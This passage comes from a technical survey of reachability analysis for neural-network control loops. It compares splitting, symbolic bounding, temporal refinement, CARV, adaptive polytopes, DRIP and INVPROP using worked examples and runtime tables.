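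| Configuration | Runtime (s) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 | |
| + parametric programming | 2,064 | 1.8× |
| + SkipLP | 1,365 | 1.5× |
| Guided cells instead of the grid | 28 | 49× |

Overall, the analysis became 136 times faster, mostly because of better cell placement. Guided splitting was limited to 750 cells, or 9,000 linear programs per time step before any skipping, compared with 187,500 for the grid's 15,625 cells.

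A uniform grid with four pieces per variable (4,096 cells) failed, but guided splitting succeeded with fewer than a fifth as many cells. A uniform grid with about as many cells as the guided split would have only three pieces per variable (729 cells).

The runtime fell by a factor of 49, although the number of cells fell only by a factor of 21. One possible reason is that 750 is an upper limit, and the algorithm stops early when no cut is worth making. SkipLP may also save more time on guided cells, because a uniform grid has many cells outside the final box, and SkipLP cannot rule out that those cells will extend the box.

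The comparison somewhat understates how well grids can perform. The formula that generated this controller's training data uses the three positions and one of the three velocities. If the trained network also ignores the other two velocities, splitting along them gains little. A grid that split only the other four variables would have had 5⁴ = 625 cells, but Rober and colleagues did not report one. Choosing such a grid requires knowing in advance which variables matter, whereas guided splitting can identify them from the samples.

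### An error that finer cells cannot remove

The reference solution with 100 × 100 cells still had some error, so splitting the backreachable set cannot reduce the error below a certain level. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute this remaining error to the steps the analysis has already completed.

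When HyBReach-LP computes the set two steps before the target, it requires each state to pass through the stored box one step before the target and then enter the target with a control between CROWN's bounds. Small cells make the bounds tight for the first move, but the second move uses a single pair of bounds that holds over the whole stored box. A linear program can't encode a choice between the tight bounds from individual cells, so keeping them would require a separate program for every possible sequence of cells. With 12 cells and five steps, there are 12⁵, or about 250,000, sequences.

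In the double integrator, for example, this lets in states that don't belong. Let the target be the square where position and velocity both range from 0 to 1, and suppose the network outputs zero acceleration everywhere nearby. The states that enter the target in one step form a slanted parallelogram of area 1, and the stored box around it has area 2. The state with position 0.6 and velocity 0.6 is in the box but not in the parallelogram, since it moves on to position 1.2. If the bounds on the network were exact, the linear program would exclude this state. But suppose the bounds over the whole box allow accelerations down to −0.4, which would move the state to position 1 and velocity 0.2, inside the target. Every state that leads to (0.6, 0.6) then remains in the set one step further back, no matter how small the cells are there.

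The error floor therefore requires both a stored shape that doesn't fit the backprojection set and inexact bounds on the network. The one-neuron loop has no floor because the backprojection set of an interval is again an interval, which the stored shape fits perfectly. To get a better fit in other cases, Rober and colleagues tried boxes rotated to the angle with the smallest area, but with 100 guided cells the error again levelled off above zero.

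### Splitting the target set

The hybrid method, HyBReach-LP⁺, also splits the target set. It runs a complete backward analysis for each piece of the target, splitting the backreachable set at every step as before, and takes the union of the results only at the end. This is the backward counterpart of the forward grid, since both methods split the set from which the analysis starts and keep the pieces separate over the whole horizon.

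In the double-integrator example, cutting the target into a 2 × 2 grid of squares gives four smaller parallelograms. The tightest boxes around them have a combined area of 1.5 instead of 2, and none contains the state (0.6, 0.6). With an m × m grid, the combined area is 1 + 1/m, which approaches the true area of 1 as m grows. CROWN also has smaller boxes to cover, which tightens the bounds for the later moves.

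Splitting only the target works badly because the backreachable set also depends on the control limits, and it stays large even when the target is tiny. In this example, with accelerations from −1 to 1, the backreachable box for the undivided square target has an area of 9. If the target shrank to a single point, the box would still have an area of 2, and CROWN would have to bound the network over all of it.

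Rober and colleagues compared the three strategies on the double integrator, averaging the error at the fifth step over five randomly placed targets. Splitting only the target did worst. Splitting only the backreachable set did better until its error stopped falling. The hybrid's error fell below that level and, for the same computation time, was nearly ten times lower than that of either strategy alone.

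Two of the tested configurations use 144 guided cells each. One gets all of them by dividing the backreachable set and leaves the target whole. The other divides the target into 4 × 4 pieces and uses 9 guided cells for each. Both require 2,880 linear programs, counting two per state variable, cell and step. The error stays at its floor when the target is whole but is close to zero when the target is divided.

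With the target fixed at 2 × 2 pieces, adding more cells to the backreachable set reduced the error only until it levelled off again, at a lower value than before. Splitting the target more finely kept reducing the error up to the finest split Rober and colleagues tried. But they split the target with a uniform grid and tested this only in two dimensions. For the quadrotor, four pieces per variable would mean 4,096 separate backward analyses. They suggest guided cuts for the target too, but did not test them.

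## Bounding one time step at a time or several together

Some of the error that finer cells cannot remove comes from the boxes stored at earlier time steps, so storing fewer of these boxes can also improve accuracy.

A concrete analysis computes an explicit set after every step and starts the next step from that set. A symbolic analysis keeps the equations of several steps together and computes an explicit set only for the last one. Over two forward steps, the concrete analysis finds one box containing f(x) for every initial state x, then another containing f(y) for every state y in the first box. The symbolic analysis bounds f(f(x)) directly, so the second step starts only from states that f can produce from an initial state.

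### A map that rotates the plane

The standard illustration leaves out the network altogether. Take a map that rotates the plane by 45° per step:

x₁′ = 0.707(x₁ − x₂), x₂′ = 0.707(x₁ + x₂).

The initial set in this example is the square where both variables range from −1 to 1. One step rotates it by 45° into a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond has half-width √2. In the next step, the concrete analysis rotates this whole box, including the corners outside the diamond, so the new box has half-width 2. The half-width grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so after eight steps it is 16 and the box has 256 times the area of the initial square. The true set after eight steps is the initial square again, because eight rotations by 45° make a full turn.

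The symbolic analysis substitutes the first step into the second:

x₁″ = 0.707(x₁′ − x₂′) = −x₂.

The x₁ terms cancel, so x₁″ ranges only from −1 to 1. The stored box loses this cancellation because it lets x₁′ and x₂′ vary independently. It contains the state (1.41, −1.41), although x₁′ reaches 1.41 only from the corner (1, −1), where x₂′ is 0. Bounding all eight steps together gives exactly the initial square.

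Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) prove in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* that bounding the joined steps directly can reduce this compounding of errors in systems with neural networks. Joining the steps does not remove the looseness of the network bounds themselves. In the one-neuron loop, every reachable set is an interval, which a one-dimensional box fits exactly, so joining the three steps from [−1, 2] gives the same intervals as taking them one at a time.

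### Three backward methods

BReach-LP is a concrete method. To find the states k steps before the target, it requires only that they move into the stored box for k − 1 steps before the target. HyBReach-LP also requires them to continue from there to the target. Its linear programs contain a state xᵢ and a control uᵢ for every step i from −k to −1, with the constraints

Φᵢxᵢ + βᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ Ψᵢxᵢ + αᵢ,
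xᵢ₊₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ + c,
xᵢ₊₁ ∈ P̄ᵢ₊₁,

where P̄₀ is the target. Minimizing and maximizing each variable of x₋ₖ gives the box P̄₋ₖ. HyBReach-LP then runs CROWN again on this box, which is usually much smaller than the backreachable box, and uses the tighter bounds in all the programs for steps further back.

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* introduced BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP. ReBReach-LP runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon and then, in a second pass, solves another series of linear programs with the constraints of all the steps to shrink the boxes. The later HyBReach-LP applies these constraints in the first pass.

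Rober and colleagues compared the three on the double integrator over five steps, before and after they added parametric programming and SkipLP:

| Method | Original runtime (s) | Improved runtime (s) | Error at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 1.540 | 0.855 | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 2.243 | 0.838 | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.410 | 1.425 | 2.97 |

In each direction, the last box is about 2.4 times as wide as necessary with HyBReach-LP and twice as wide with ReBReach-LP. ReBReach-LP's second pass probably helps because CROWN can bound the network over the boxes from the first pass, whereas HyBReach-LP has to start each new step with bounds over the larger backreachable box.

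With the improved solver setup, HyBReach-LP is more accurate than BReach-LP without taking measurably longer, so there is little reason to use BReach-LP on a problem of this size. ReBReach-LP takes 70% longer than HyBReach-LP and reduces the error by a further 37%. Rober and colleagues chose HyBReach-LP as their default.

### How the problems grow

Joining steps leaves the number of linear programs unchanged, but a program for k joined steps has k times as many variables and constraints as a one-step program. On the double integrator, the program for the fifth step back has 15 state and control variables instead of 3. The programs for all five steps together contain three times as many variables as those in the concrete analysis. The original runtime rose by less than half, probably because much of it was solver overhead.

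For longer horizons, the solve time depends on whether the solver exploits the structure of the problem. Each constraint involves only neighbouring steps, so an interior-point solver that uses this structure does work per iteration proportional to k. A solver that treats the constraints as one dense matrix may need work that grows with k³.

Forward symbolic analysis can use CROWN without a linear program. Joining k steps of a network with m layers gives a network with about km layers, and CROWN's operation count grows with the square of the number of layers. The work of computing every set up to step T directly from the initial set therefore grows roughly with T³. Measurements in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) fit this pattern. For a ground robot with nonlinear dynamics, computing the first 40 sets took 390 seconds, after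 which the computer ran out of memory. Rober and How estimate that all 52 sets would have taken 864 seconds, close to the 857 seconds that cubic growth from the first 40 would give.

The work of solving a mixed-integer program can grow much faster. Each joined step adds roughly the same number of constraints and integer variables, but with m integer variables per step, the search over k steps may have to examine up to 2ᵏᵐ combinations. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, derive this worst case and note that typical solve times are more reasonable. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks (2026)* describes a compromise for another exact encoding, whose size also grows with the number of unstable neurons over all the steps. It limits the size by replacing the exact encoding of some of these neurons with the triangle between their bounding lines.

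### Fixed schedules

For a nonlinear plant, a fully symbolic analysis is often too slow and a fully concrete one too loose. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) alternate between the two in *OVERT*, an approach they call hybrid-symbolic. The user divides the horizon into intervals, for example of 5, 10 and 5 steps. Within each interval, the method computes one-step boxes for all but the last step. It then computes the last box from all the interval's steps jointly, which makes it tighter, and uses it as the starting set for the next interval. The joint computation needs the one-step boxes because they define the regions where the bounds on the plant's nonlinear functions must hold.

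They tested the schedule on a pendulum over 25 steps, with joint computations at steps 10, 20 and 25. The goal was to prove that the angle never falls below about −12 degrees. The hybrid-symbolic sets proved this, but the one-step boxes were too loose. With a controller of two layers of 50 neurons, the one-step analysis took just under 4 minutes and the hybrid-symbolic one just under 12, a threefold increase that is far below the exponential worst case.

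*OVERT* can also avoid the final box by adding the unsafe region to the constraints and using the solver to check whether any trajectory reaches it. The solver then only has to determine yes or no, instead of finding exact limits on every variable. This took 77 seconds for a pendulum controller with layers of 25 neurons, compared with 99 for computing the sets, and 79 seconds instead of 232 for TORA, the cart with an actuator. However, the approach gives no sets to inspect, and over long horizons it still needs occasional boxes to keep the problem small.

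Rober and colleagues applied a similar schedule to backward analysis of a nonlinear ground robot, with a symbolic step after every three concrete steps. The symbolic boxes were visibly tighter, but they still loosened over time, partly because error kept accumulating in the intermediate boxes and partly because the true sets became less rectangular.

A fixed interval is hard to choose. In the rotation example, an interval of two steps makes every box as small as possible, because two steps rotate the square onto itself. An interval of three is worse, giving a box of half-width 2 after six steps when 1 would be enough. An interval of eight gives the exact set at step 8, but the one-step box at step 7 has half-width 11.3, eight times what is necessary. Long intervals therefore tighten some boxes but leave very loose ones between them, and an obstacle near a loose box can cause a false alarm.

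### Choosing the schedule from a time budget

Sidrane and Tumova's temporal refinement algorithm selects the intervals during the analysis. The user supplies a time budget, and the algorithm works in two phases.

In the search phase, it computes the sets for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time joining all the steps from the initial set. After each computation, it divides the time taken by the number of joined steps and keeps the largest result so far. It multiplies this by the number of steps in the full horizon to get a rough estimate of the time still needed. For a ten-step horizon, if the largest result so far is 5 seconds per joined step, the estimate is 50 seconds, and the search continues only if more than 50 seconds of the time budget remain.

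In the jump phase, the algorithm covers the rest of the horizon in jumps no longer than the longest one computed successfully in the search. It makes the jumps nearly equal because a short one at the end would leave a loose final set. For example, if the search reached step 4 of 10, the six remaining steps become two jumps of three instead of one of four and one of two. If a computation exceeds its time limit, later jumps become one step shorter.

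The search phase spends much of its time on the early sets, which is often worthwhile because errors there carry over into all later sets. With an unlimited budget, the search continues to the end of the horizon, and the analysis becomes fully symbolic.

The largest gains were on a model of a car with four state variables, over ten steps:

| Controller | Method | Runtime (s) | Total volume relative to samples | Total width relative to samples |
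|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | One step at a time | 10.3 | 37.7 | 1.88 |
| 100 neurons | Hand-tuned schedule | 400 | 4.90 | 1.31 |
| 100 neurons | Temporal refinement | 117 | 3.89 | 1.28 |
| 200 neurons | One step at a time | 11.1 | 37.9 | 1.85 |
| 200 neurons | Hand-tuned schedule | 378 | 5.29 | 1.30 |
| 200 neurons | Temporal refinement | 131 | 4.43 | 1.29 |

A value of 1 in the last two columns means the boxes are no larger than the smallest boxes around a million samples. On the car, temporal refinement took 65% to 71% less time than the hand-tuned schedule and produced slightly smaller sets. On the pendulum and TORA, it took 21% and 24% less time for about the same error. When it ran for longer than the hand-tuned schedule, it reduced the error on the pendulum by 40%.

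These savings partly reflect hindsight, because Sidrane and Tumova ran the algorithm with many budgets and then selected runs whose error matched that of the hand-tuned schedule. A larger budget usually gives tighter sets, but not always, so a user with a new problem would not know which budget to choose. The estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of joined steps, so the analysis can exceed its budget when time grows faster.

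### Refining only where a set touches an obstacle

A loose set does no harm if it stays clear of every obstacle. Rober and How base their algorithm on this observation and call it Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification, or CARV. It computes one-step boxes and checks each against the obstacles. As long as there is no overlap, it continues. If the box at step t overlaps an obstacle, CARV recomputes that box symbolically:

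1. It looks back through the previous steps, up to a limit k_max chosen by the user, for sets that it has already refined. From each of these it joins the steps up to t, starting with the most recent, and stops as soon as the new box clears the obstacle.
2. If none of them helps, it goes back to the initial set in jumps of k_max steps and then recomputes the boxes at those points in order, each from the previous one.
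3. If the box at step t still overlaps the obstacle, CARV ends without a proof.

For a collision at step 35 with k_max = 10, the second stage goes back to steps 25, 15, 5 and 0. It then computes the box at step 5 from the initial set, the box at step 15 from the box at step 5, and so on up to step 35. Some wrapping remains, but it accumulates over four jumps instead of 35 steps.

Rober and How compared CARV with splitting, a fully symbolic analysis and a fixed schedule, using CROWN for all four. Rober later added a nonlinear quadrotor with six state variables:

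| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 20.79 s | 540.10 s | no proof |
| Fully symbolic | 29.42 s | out of memory | no proof |
| Fixed schedule | no proof (1.77 s) | no proof (9.71 s) | no proof (35.41 s) |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s | 32.48 s |

On the ground robot, CARV was 58 times faster than splitting. Splitting needed a grid of 6 × 6 × 18 cells, which required 33,696 one-step sets and filled the computer's 32 GB of memory. Rober and How found this grid by trial and error, so a guided split might have needed fewer cells. CARV computed only one-step boxes until step 35, when the second obstacle triggered a refinement.

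The fixed schedule took about as long as CARV on the robot but failed because two of its boxes touched an obstacle. Rober and How varied the interval from 6 to 24 steps to see whether another would work. Both methods failed below 8 steps and succeeded at 8, but only CARV succeeded at the larger intervals they tested. The fixed schedule probably fails at longer intervals because the one-step boxes between its symbolic ones are loose. CARV refines such boxes when they touch an obstacle.

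The fixed schedule succeeded only narrowly. Even with its best interval, it failed when the obstacles' radii, originally 2.2 and 1.6, grew by 0.002. Splitting on the same grid as before worked up to an increase of 0.11. CARV worked up to an increase of 0.20 with k_max = 10 and 0.29 with k_max = 24. No method that stores boxes can work beyond an increase of 0.33.

CARV's advantage depends on how much of the path is near an obstacle. If the one-step boxes collide often, it has to refine often, and it takes longest when it fails, because it tries every refinement first. Its sets are also refined for one arrangement of obstacles. If someone adds an obstacle, the sets remain valid but may need further refinement near it. Rober and How did not compare CARV with temporal refinement. They suggest that k_max could be set from a time budget.

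### Covering an unlimited horizon

A backward analysis can stop early if the first backprojection bound lies inside the obstacle, as it does for the quadrotor. It can also stop early if the first backprojection set is empty because the controller never steers into the obstacle from anywhere, since all the sets further back are then empty too.

Rober and colleagues' general result covers the case where the bound first falls inside the target at step k, so that P̄₋ₖ lies inside X_T. After j steps, a state that reaches the target in k + j steps is in the k-step backprojection set and therefore in the target, so the original state also belongs to the j-step set. Repeating the argument places that state in the target or in one of the first k sets. A starting set that avoids the target and the first k bounds is therefore safe over any horizon, provided that the system stays in the operating region.

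With BReach-LP, it is correct to stop sooner, as soon as a box lies inside the previous box, which is one step nearer the target. Each box contains every state that moves into *any* part of the previous one. If the new box lies inside the previous box, all the states that lead into that previous box are therefore already in it, and the same holds for every step further back.

The shortcut can fail for HyBReach-LP, whose boxes need only contain the states that continue to the target. Suppose the loop rotates the state by 45° and divides its distance from the origin by 1.3 at each step. Symbolic analysis backward from the square target gives boxes with half-widths of 1.84, 1.69 and 3.11. The second box lies inside the first, but the third does not, so stopping after two steps would miss dangerous states. The proof by Rober and colleagues therefore requires the bound to lie inside an exact backprojection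 set or the target itself. It is also sound to take one extra concrete step from the stored box and check that the result lies inside that box.

Neither test is guaranteed to succeed. For the target [0.5, 1], the one-neuron loop's backprojection sets are [1, 2], [2, 4], [4, 8] and so on. Each set starts where the previous one ends, so the analysis can stop only when the sets leave the operating region.

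## Polytopes and repeated relaxation over a smaller region

Most of the methods so far store each set as a box, and a box around a slanted set contains extra states that loosen the bounds at every later step. A polytope can fit the set more closely because its facets can be at any angle. However, a polytope requires computing more bounds, and it helps only if its facets face in useful directions.

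### What more facets gain

Each facet takes one bound, in the direction it faces, so a box in the plane takes four.

In the 45° rotation, the boxes grew by a factor of √2 per step because they included corners outside the rotated square. Also bounding the four diagonal directions removes this growth, but requires eight bounds per step instead of four. The initial square extends a distance of 1 from the origin in the axis directions and √2 in the diagonal directions. Each rotation maps the axis directions onto the diagonal ones and vice versa, which swaps the two distances, so the eight bounds describe the rotated square exactly after every step.

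Adding more facets tightens the bound by less and less. The smallest square around a disc has 27% more area than the disc, the smallest regular octagon has 5.5% more, and the smallest regular polygon with 35 sides has 0.3% more. Everett and colleagues used Reach-LP to compute forward sets as boxes and as polytopes with 8 and 35 facets. The sets became tighter with each increase, and the runtime grew linearly with the number of facets. They plot the sets but don't report areas or runtimes, so the size of the gain on their system is unclear.

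Using a polytope other than a box takes more computation. Reach-LP's closed form works for boxes, so a set with slanted faces requires the slower linear programs. The number of useful directions also grows with the dimension. The counterpart of an octagon for n state variables, with diagonals for every pair of variables, has 2n² directions, which is 72 for a quadrotor with six state variables, compared with 12 for a box.

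### Facet directions from the weights

A fixed template such as the octagon suits the rotation, but few systems turn by exactly 45° per step. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab instead derive the template directions from the network and the plant.

Take an affine map y = Wx + b and a current set {x : Cx ≤ d}. If W is invertible, then x = W⁻¹(y − b), and substituting this into Cx ≤ d gives

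CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b.

The rows of CW⁻¹ are therefore the exact facet directions of the new set. In the rotation example, these directions alternate at each step between a box's four directions and the four diagonals, so four bounds per step are enough to compute the sets exactly, half as many as the octagon needs.

Weight matrices are usually not square. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, the new set is a flat sheet in a higher-dimensional space. The method then uses the pseudoinverse of W in place of W⁻¹ and adds pairs of facets that enclose the sheet from both sides. This is still exact if W has full rank. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, many inputs produce the same output, and the pseudoinverse gives only a plausible guess at the facet directions. A bad guess loosens the set but keeps it sound, because the method still computes a valid bound in each chosen direction. A ReLU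 layer adds one facet per neuron, since its outputs cannot be negative.

After the last layer, the method discards one of any two directions within about 11 degrees of each other, because otherwise the number of facets would keep growing with every layer. It does this separately for Ax and for the network's contribution Bπ(x), and uses both lists of directions for the next state.

Entesari and Fazlyab compute the bounds by joining all the steps from the initial box and splitting that box where necessary. They never use the slanted sets as inputs to a later step, so the method needs no linear programs, and a badly chosen facet loosens only the set it belongs to.

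| System | Method | Bounds | Runtime (s) | Runtime per bound (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Reach-LP, greedy splitting | 24 | 1.08 | 0.045 |
| Double integrator | ReachLipBnB | 24 | 2.45 | 0.102 |
| Double integrator | Adaptive polytopes | 74 | 9.96 | 0.134 |
| Quadrotor, 12 steps | Reach-LP, greedy splitting | 144 | 18.8 | 0.13 |
| Quadrotor, 12 steps | ReachLipBnB | 192 | 2,170 | 11.3 |
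| Quadrotor, 12 steps | Adaptive polytopes | 426 | 214 | 0.50 |

On the double integrator, the adaptive method's plotted sets are much tighter than those of the other two methods, especially at later steps, but Entesari and Fazlyab report no areas. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the facets, because Reach-LP starts each step from the previous box while the adaptive method bounds all the steps jointly. Joint bounds would probably have tightened the later sets even with ordinary boxes.

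### Relaxing the network again over the result

In backward analysis, the shape of the stored set is only part of the problem. BReach-LP runs CROWN on the whole backreachable box, which can be many times larger than the backprojection set, so the bounds on the network are loose where they matter. Yet the result of that first pass is a smaller region that is certain to contain the backprojection set. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, run CROWN again on this smaller region and repeat:

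1. Take BReach-LP's backreachable box as the first region.
2. Run CROWN on the closed loop over the current region, once for each facet of the target.
3. Add the resulting inequalities to those that already define the region.
4. Go back to step 2 with the smaller region, until the chosen number of passes is complete.

If the target is {y : Hy ≤ h}, CROWN finds a matrix M and a vector q such that

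Mx + q ≤ H·x(t+1) for every x in the region.

If a state x in the region enters the target at the next step, then H·x(t+1) ≤ h, and hence Mx + q ≤ h. This gives one new inequality for each facet of the target. These inequalities can remove only states that miss the target, so every region in the sequence contains the backprojection set.

In the one-neuron example with the target [0.5, 1], the backreachable set is [−0.5, 2]. With the slope a = 0 for the line below the ReLU, the first pass gives [0.5, 2], as before. The second pass relaxes the network over [0.5, 2], where the state is positive, so the neuron is always active and the bounds are exact. The next state is then 0.5x, which lies in the target when x is between 1 and 2. Two passes therefore find the exact set [1, 2] without splitting, whereas the earlier split at 0.75 left [0.5, 2] unchanged.

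Convergence is slower when the backprojection set contains the kink. With the target [−1, 1] and controls in [−2, 2], the backreachable set is [−3, 3] and the true backprojection set is [−1, 2]. No pass can make the neuron stable, because states on both sides of 0 reach the target. The upper limit falls from 3 to 2.33, then to 2.08 and 2.02, approaching 2 without reaching it.

The bound computation also determines the rows of M, so the facet directions don't have to be chosen separately. For the earlier example of a square target with position and velocity between 0 and 1, and a network that outputs zero acceleration nearby, the new inequalities are 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. These exactly describe the parallelogram of states that reach the target in one step.

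DRIP's inequalities treat each facet separately, so unlike BReach-LP's linear programs, they allow one acceleration for the position and another for the velocity. This loosens DRIP's bounds, but the effect shrinks with every pass because tighter bounds leave less room for the two accelerations to differ.

### Bounding a network over a polytope

CROWN's bounds on the hidden neurons have a closed form over a box. For a polytope, the obvious choices are to solve a linear program for each bound, which is slow, or to enclose the polytope in a box, which brings back states that the last pass removed.

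Everett and colleagues use the polytope's vertices instead. Every point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, so

x = Vs, with s ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + … = 1,

where the columns of V are the vertices and s holds the weights. Multiplying by V is a linear operation, so it can become an extra first layer of the network, with s as the input. A linear function of s takes its smallest value when all the weight is on one vertex. To find a neuron's lower limit, the algorithm, called CROWNSimplex, therefore evaluates a linear function at every vertex and keeps the smallest value. For the final bounds, the backward pass stops just before the extra layer, so that M and q still refer to the state.

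The parallelogram above has vertices (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose a hidden neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂). The input x₁ + x₂ is 0 or 1 at each vertex, so it is never negative in the parallelogram, and the neuron is stable. Over the box around the parallelogram, the same input ranges from −1 to 2, so CROWN would have to relax the neuron.

The number of vertices limits this technique to systems with few state variables. A polygon has as many vertices as facets, but a six-dimensional polytope with 72 facets can have up to 54,672 vertices, each of which becomes an input of the extended network. Even a box has 2ⁿ vertices in n dimensions, so the technique is impractical for the space-station model, which has 270 state variables, even before refinement.

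The number of facets can also grow quickly. Each pass adds as many inequalities as the target has facets, and the refined polytope becomes the target at the next time step. With two state variables and five passes, the polytope can have 24 facets after one time step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. Many of these inequalities are probably redundant. Everett and colleagues suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler outer set when the number of facets becomes a problem, but they didn't need to do this in their experiments.

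DRIP-HPoly, a variant that needs less computation, still stores the set as a polytope but runs CROWN on the smallest box around it. In each pass, it finds this box by solving two linear programs per state variable and never computes vertices, so it suits systems with more variables, but its bounds on the network are looser.

### What repeated relaxation achieves

Everett and colleagues tested the method's components one at a time on the double integrator, with the same small controller as before and five steps back from the target. Repeating the relaxation with ordinary boxes helped only for about the first five passes. Storing polytopes lowered the error and the runtime, since it replaces many of the linear programs with a formula. With five passes, DRIP-HPoly's bounds were almost perfect for the first three sets but still somewhat loose for the last two. Relaxing the network over the polytopes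 themselves tightened those two bounds considerably, with a similar runtime.

Without any splitting, the error at the last step was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's for a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds. This error is relative to the area of the true set, not the smallest box around it, so it also includes the error from BReach-LP's use of boxes and can't be compared with the errors given earlier for the backward methods. BReach-LP is also the loosest of those methods, with more than five times the error of HyBReach-LP.

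The ground robot result is more practical. Rober and colleagues needed nine backprojection sets to prove the robot safe for nine seconds. Everett and colleagues needed only one time step because they used extra computation to tighten it. They divided the obstacle into 2 × 2 cells and ran 15 passes for each, and the resulting one-step set lay entirely inside the obstacle. As with the quadrotor, this proves safety at every future step within the operating region, here from any starting state outside the obstacle.

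Both systems have only two state variables, so the polytopes have few vertices. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well DRIP would work on the quadrotor.

### The target as a constraint inside the network

DRIP uses the target only to shrink the region. Within each pass, CROWN bounds the hidden neurons for every state in the region, including states that will miss the target. Suppose a single ReLU neuron produces the control, and the target can be reached only with a control of at most 0.2. Then only inputs to the neuron of at most 0.2 matter, even if the input goes up to 5 elsewhere in the region.

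Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced an algorithm called INVPROP that uses this information. (A preimage is the set of inputs for which a function's output lies in a given set. With the closed loop as the function, the preimage of the target is the backprojection set.) To place a facet with direction c, the algorithm has to minimize c·x over the states x in the region that satisfy Hf(x) ≤ h. CROWN cannot handle a constraint on the output, so INVPROP moves it into the quantity to be minimized:

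c·x + γ·(Hf(x) − h).

The vector γ has one nonnegative entry for each facet of the target. These entries are Lagrange multipliers, like those β-CROWN uses to enforce a neuron's case. For a state that enters the target, every entry of Hf(x) − h is at most 0, so the added term cannot raise the value. The minimum of the new expression over the whole region is therefore a valid lower bound on c·x for the states that enter the target. With γ = 0, the method ignores the target. As in α-CROWN, gradient ascent tunes the slopes of the lines below the ReLUs, and here it also tunes γ to make the bound as tight as possible.

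In the one-neuron example, the lower limit of the backprojection set is the smallest x whose next state f(x) is at least 0.5. To bound it, we minimize x + γ(0.5 − f(x)) over [−0.5, 2]. With a = 0, f(x) is at most x, so the expression is at least (1 − γ)x + 0.5γ. Setting γ = 0 gives −0.5, which is no better than the starting interval, and γ = 1 gives 0.5. The neuron's input is now known to be positive, so f(x) = 0.5x, and in the next round γ = 2 gives the exact limit, 1. If the algorithm also adjusts the slope, it can choose a = 1 and reach this limit in the first round.

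In a deeper network, the algorithm applies the same step to the input of every hidden neuron. A tighter limit in one layer can then tighten the limits in both earlier and later layers, so INVPROP makes repeated passes from the last hidden layer back to the state. On the double integrator, at ten steps back, the repeated passes narrowed the limits in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the final set by four orders of magnitude.

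Once the hidden limits are tight, they serve for every facet, and each further direction takes only one more optimization. Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions for the double integrator. They compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP, the two-pass method that stores boxes:

| System | Method | Size of the set | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 10 steps | ReBReach-LP, with splitting | 4,021 × true area | 42.9 |
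| Double integrator, 10 steps | INVPROP, no splitting | 1.46 × true area | 17.9 |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP, no splitting | volume 64 | 11.8 |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP, 15,625 cells | volume 0.064 | 662 |
| Quadrotor | INVPROP, no splitting | volume 0.0000249 | 214 |

On the double integrator, INVPROP's set is about 2,750 times smaller and took 2.4 times less computation. Some of the difference in size comes from the 40 facets, since a box fits a long slanted set badly however tight the bounds are. On the quadrotor, both methods compute a box around the three position variables, and the volumes still differ by a factor of about 2,570, although the paper's text gives 257. INVPROP was about three times as fast as ReBReach-LP with 15,625 cells but took 18 times as long as ReBReach-LP without splitting, so the linear programs are still the better choice for an engineer who needs only a rough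 bound.

DRIP would have been a closer comparison, since it also shrinks the region repeatedly and stores polytopes. Kotha and colleagues left it out because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps, and say only that their method, INVPROP, did better in preliminary experiments. They see INVPROP's main weakness as poor scaling with network depth. Tightening every hidden layer takes time quadratic in the number of layers, and each joined time step adds layers. For deep networks, they apply the target constraint only to the layers nearest the output.

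The same technique helps with yes-or-no questions about a network. To prove that no input violates a property, a verifier can assume a violation and use it as the output constraint. α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP for this purpose. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN without INVPROP proved 48 of 116 difficult properties within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP let it prove six more.

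### Preimage bounds in 2025 and 2026

In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) alternate between computing forward bounds and applying the target constraint, without multipliers. They first bound every neuron forward from the region. They then work backward, using the target to narrow the output interval of each neuron in the last hidden layer. If a neuron's activation function only rises or only falls over its interval, they invert the function to narrow the neuron's input interval too, and continue backward toward the state. The narrower intervals tighten the bounds in the next forward pass.

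The method's final bounds give both an inner and an outer set. For each facet i of the target, affine functions Lᵢ(x) and Uᵢ(x) bound the corresponding output from below and above. States where every Uᵢ(x) is at most hᵢ are certain to reach the target, and states where some Lᵢ(x) exceeds hᵢ are certain to miss it. The method splits the remaining region along a state variable or at several neurons together, whichever is expected to narrow the gap between the inner and outer sets most. Splitting p neurons into three intervals each would normally give 3ᵖ cases, but the method nests the cuts so that there are at most 2p + 1. For ten neurons, that means at most 21 cases instead of 59,049.

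The method works only for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, whose largest and smallest coefficients bound the function's values. An engineer with a ReLU controller would have to train a Bernstein network to imitate it, and the proof would apply only to the imitation. In Albool and Shoukry's test on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the guarantee likewise covers a substitute, a network that represents a linearized version of the closed loop. They check its agreement with the actual simulator only by experiment.

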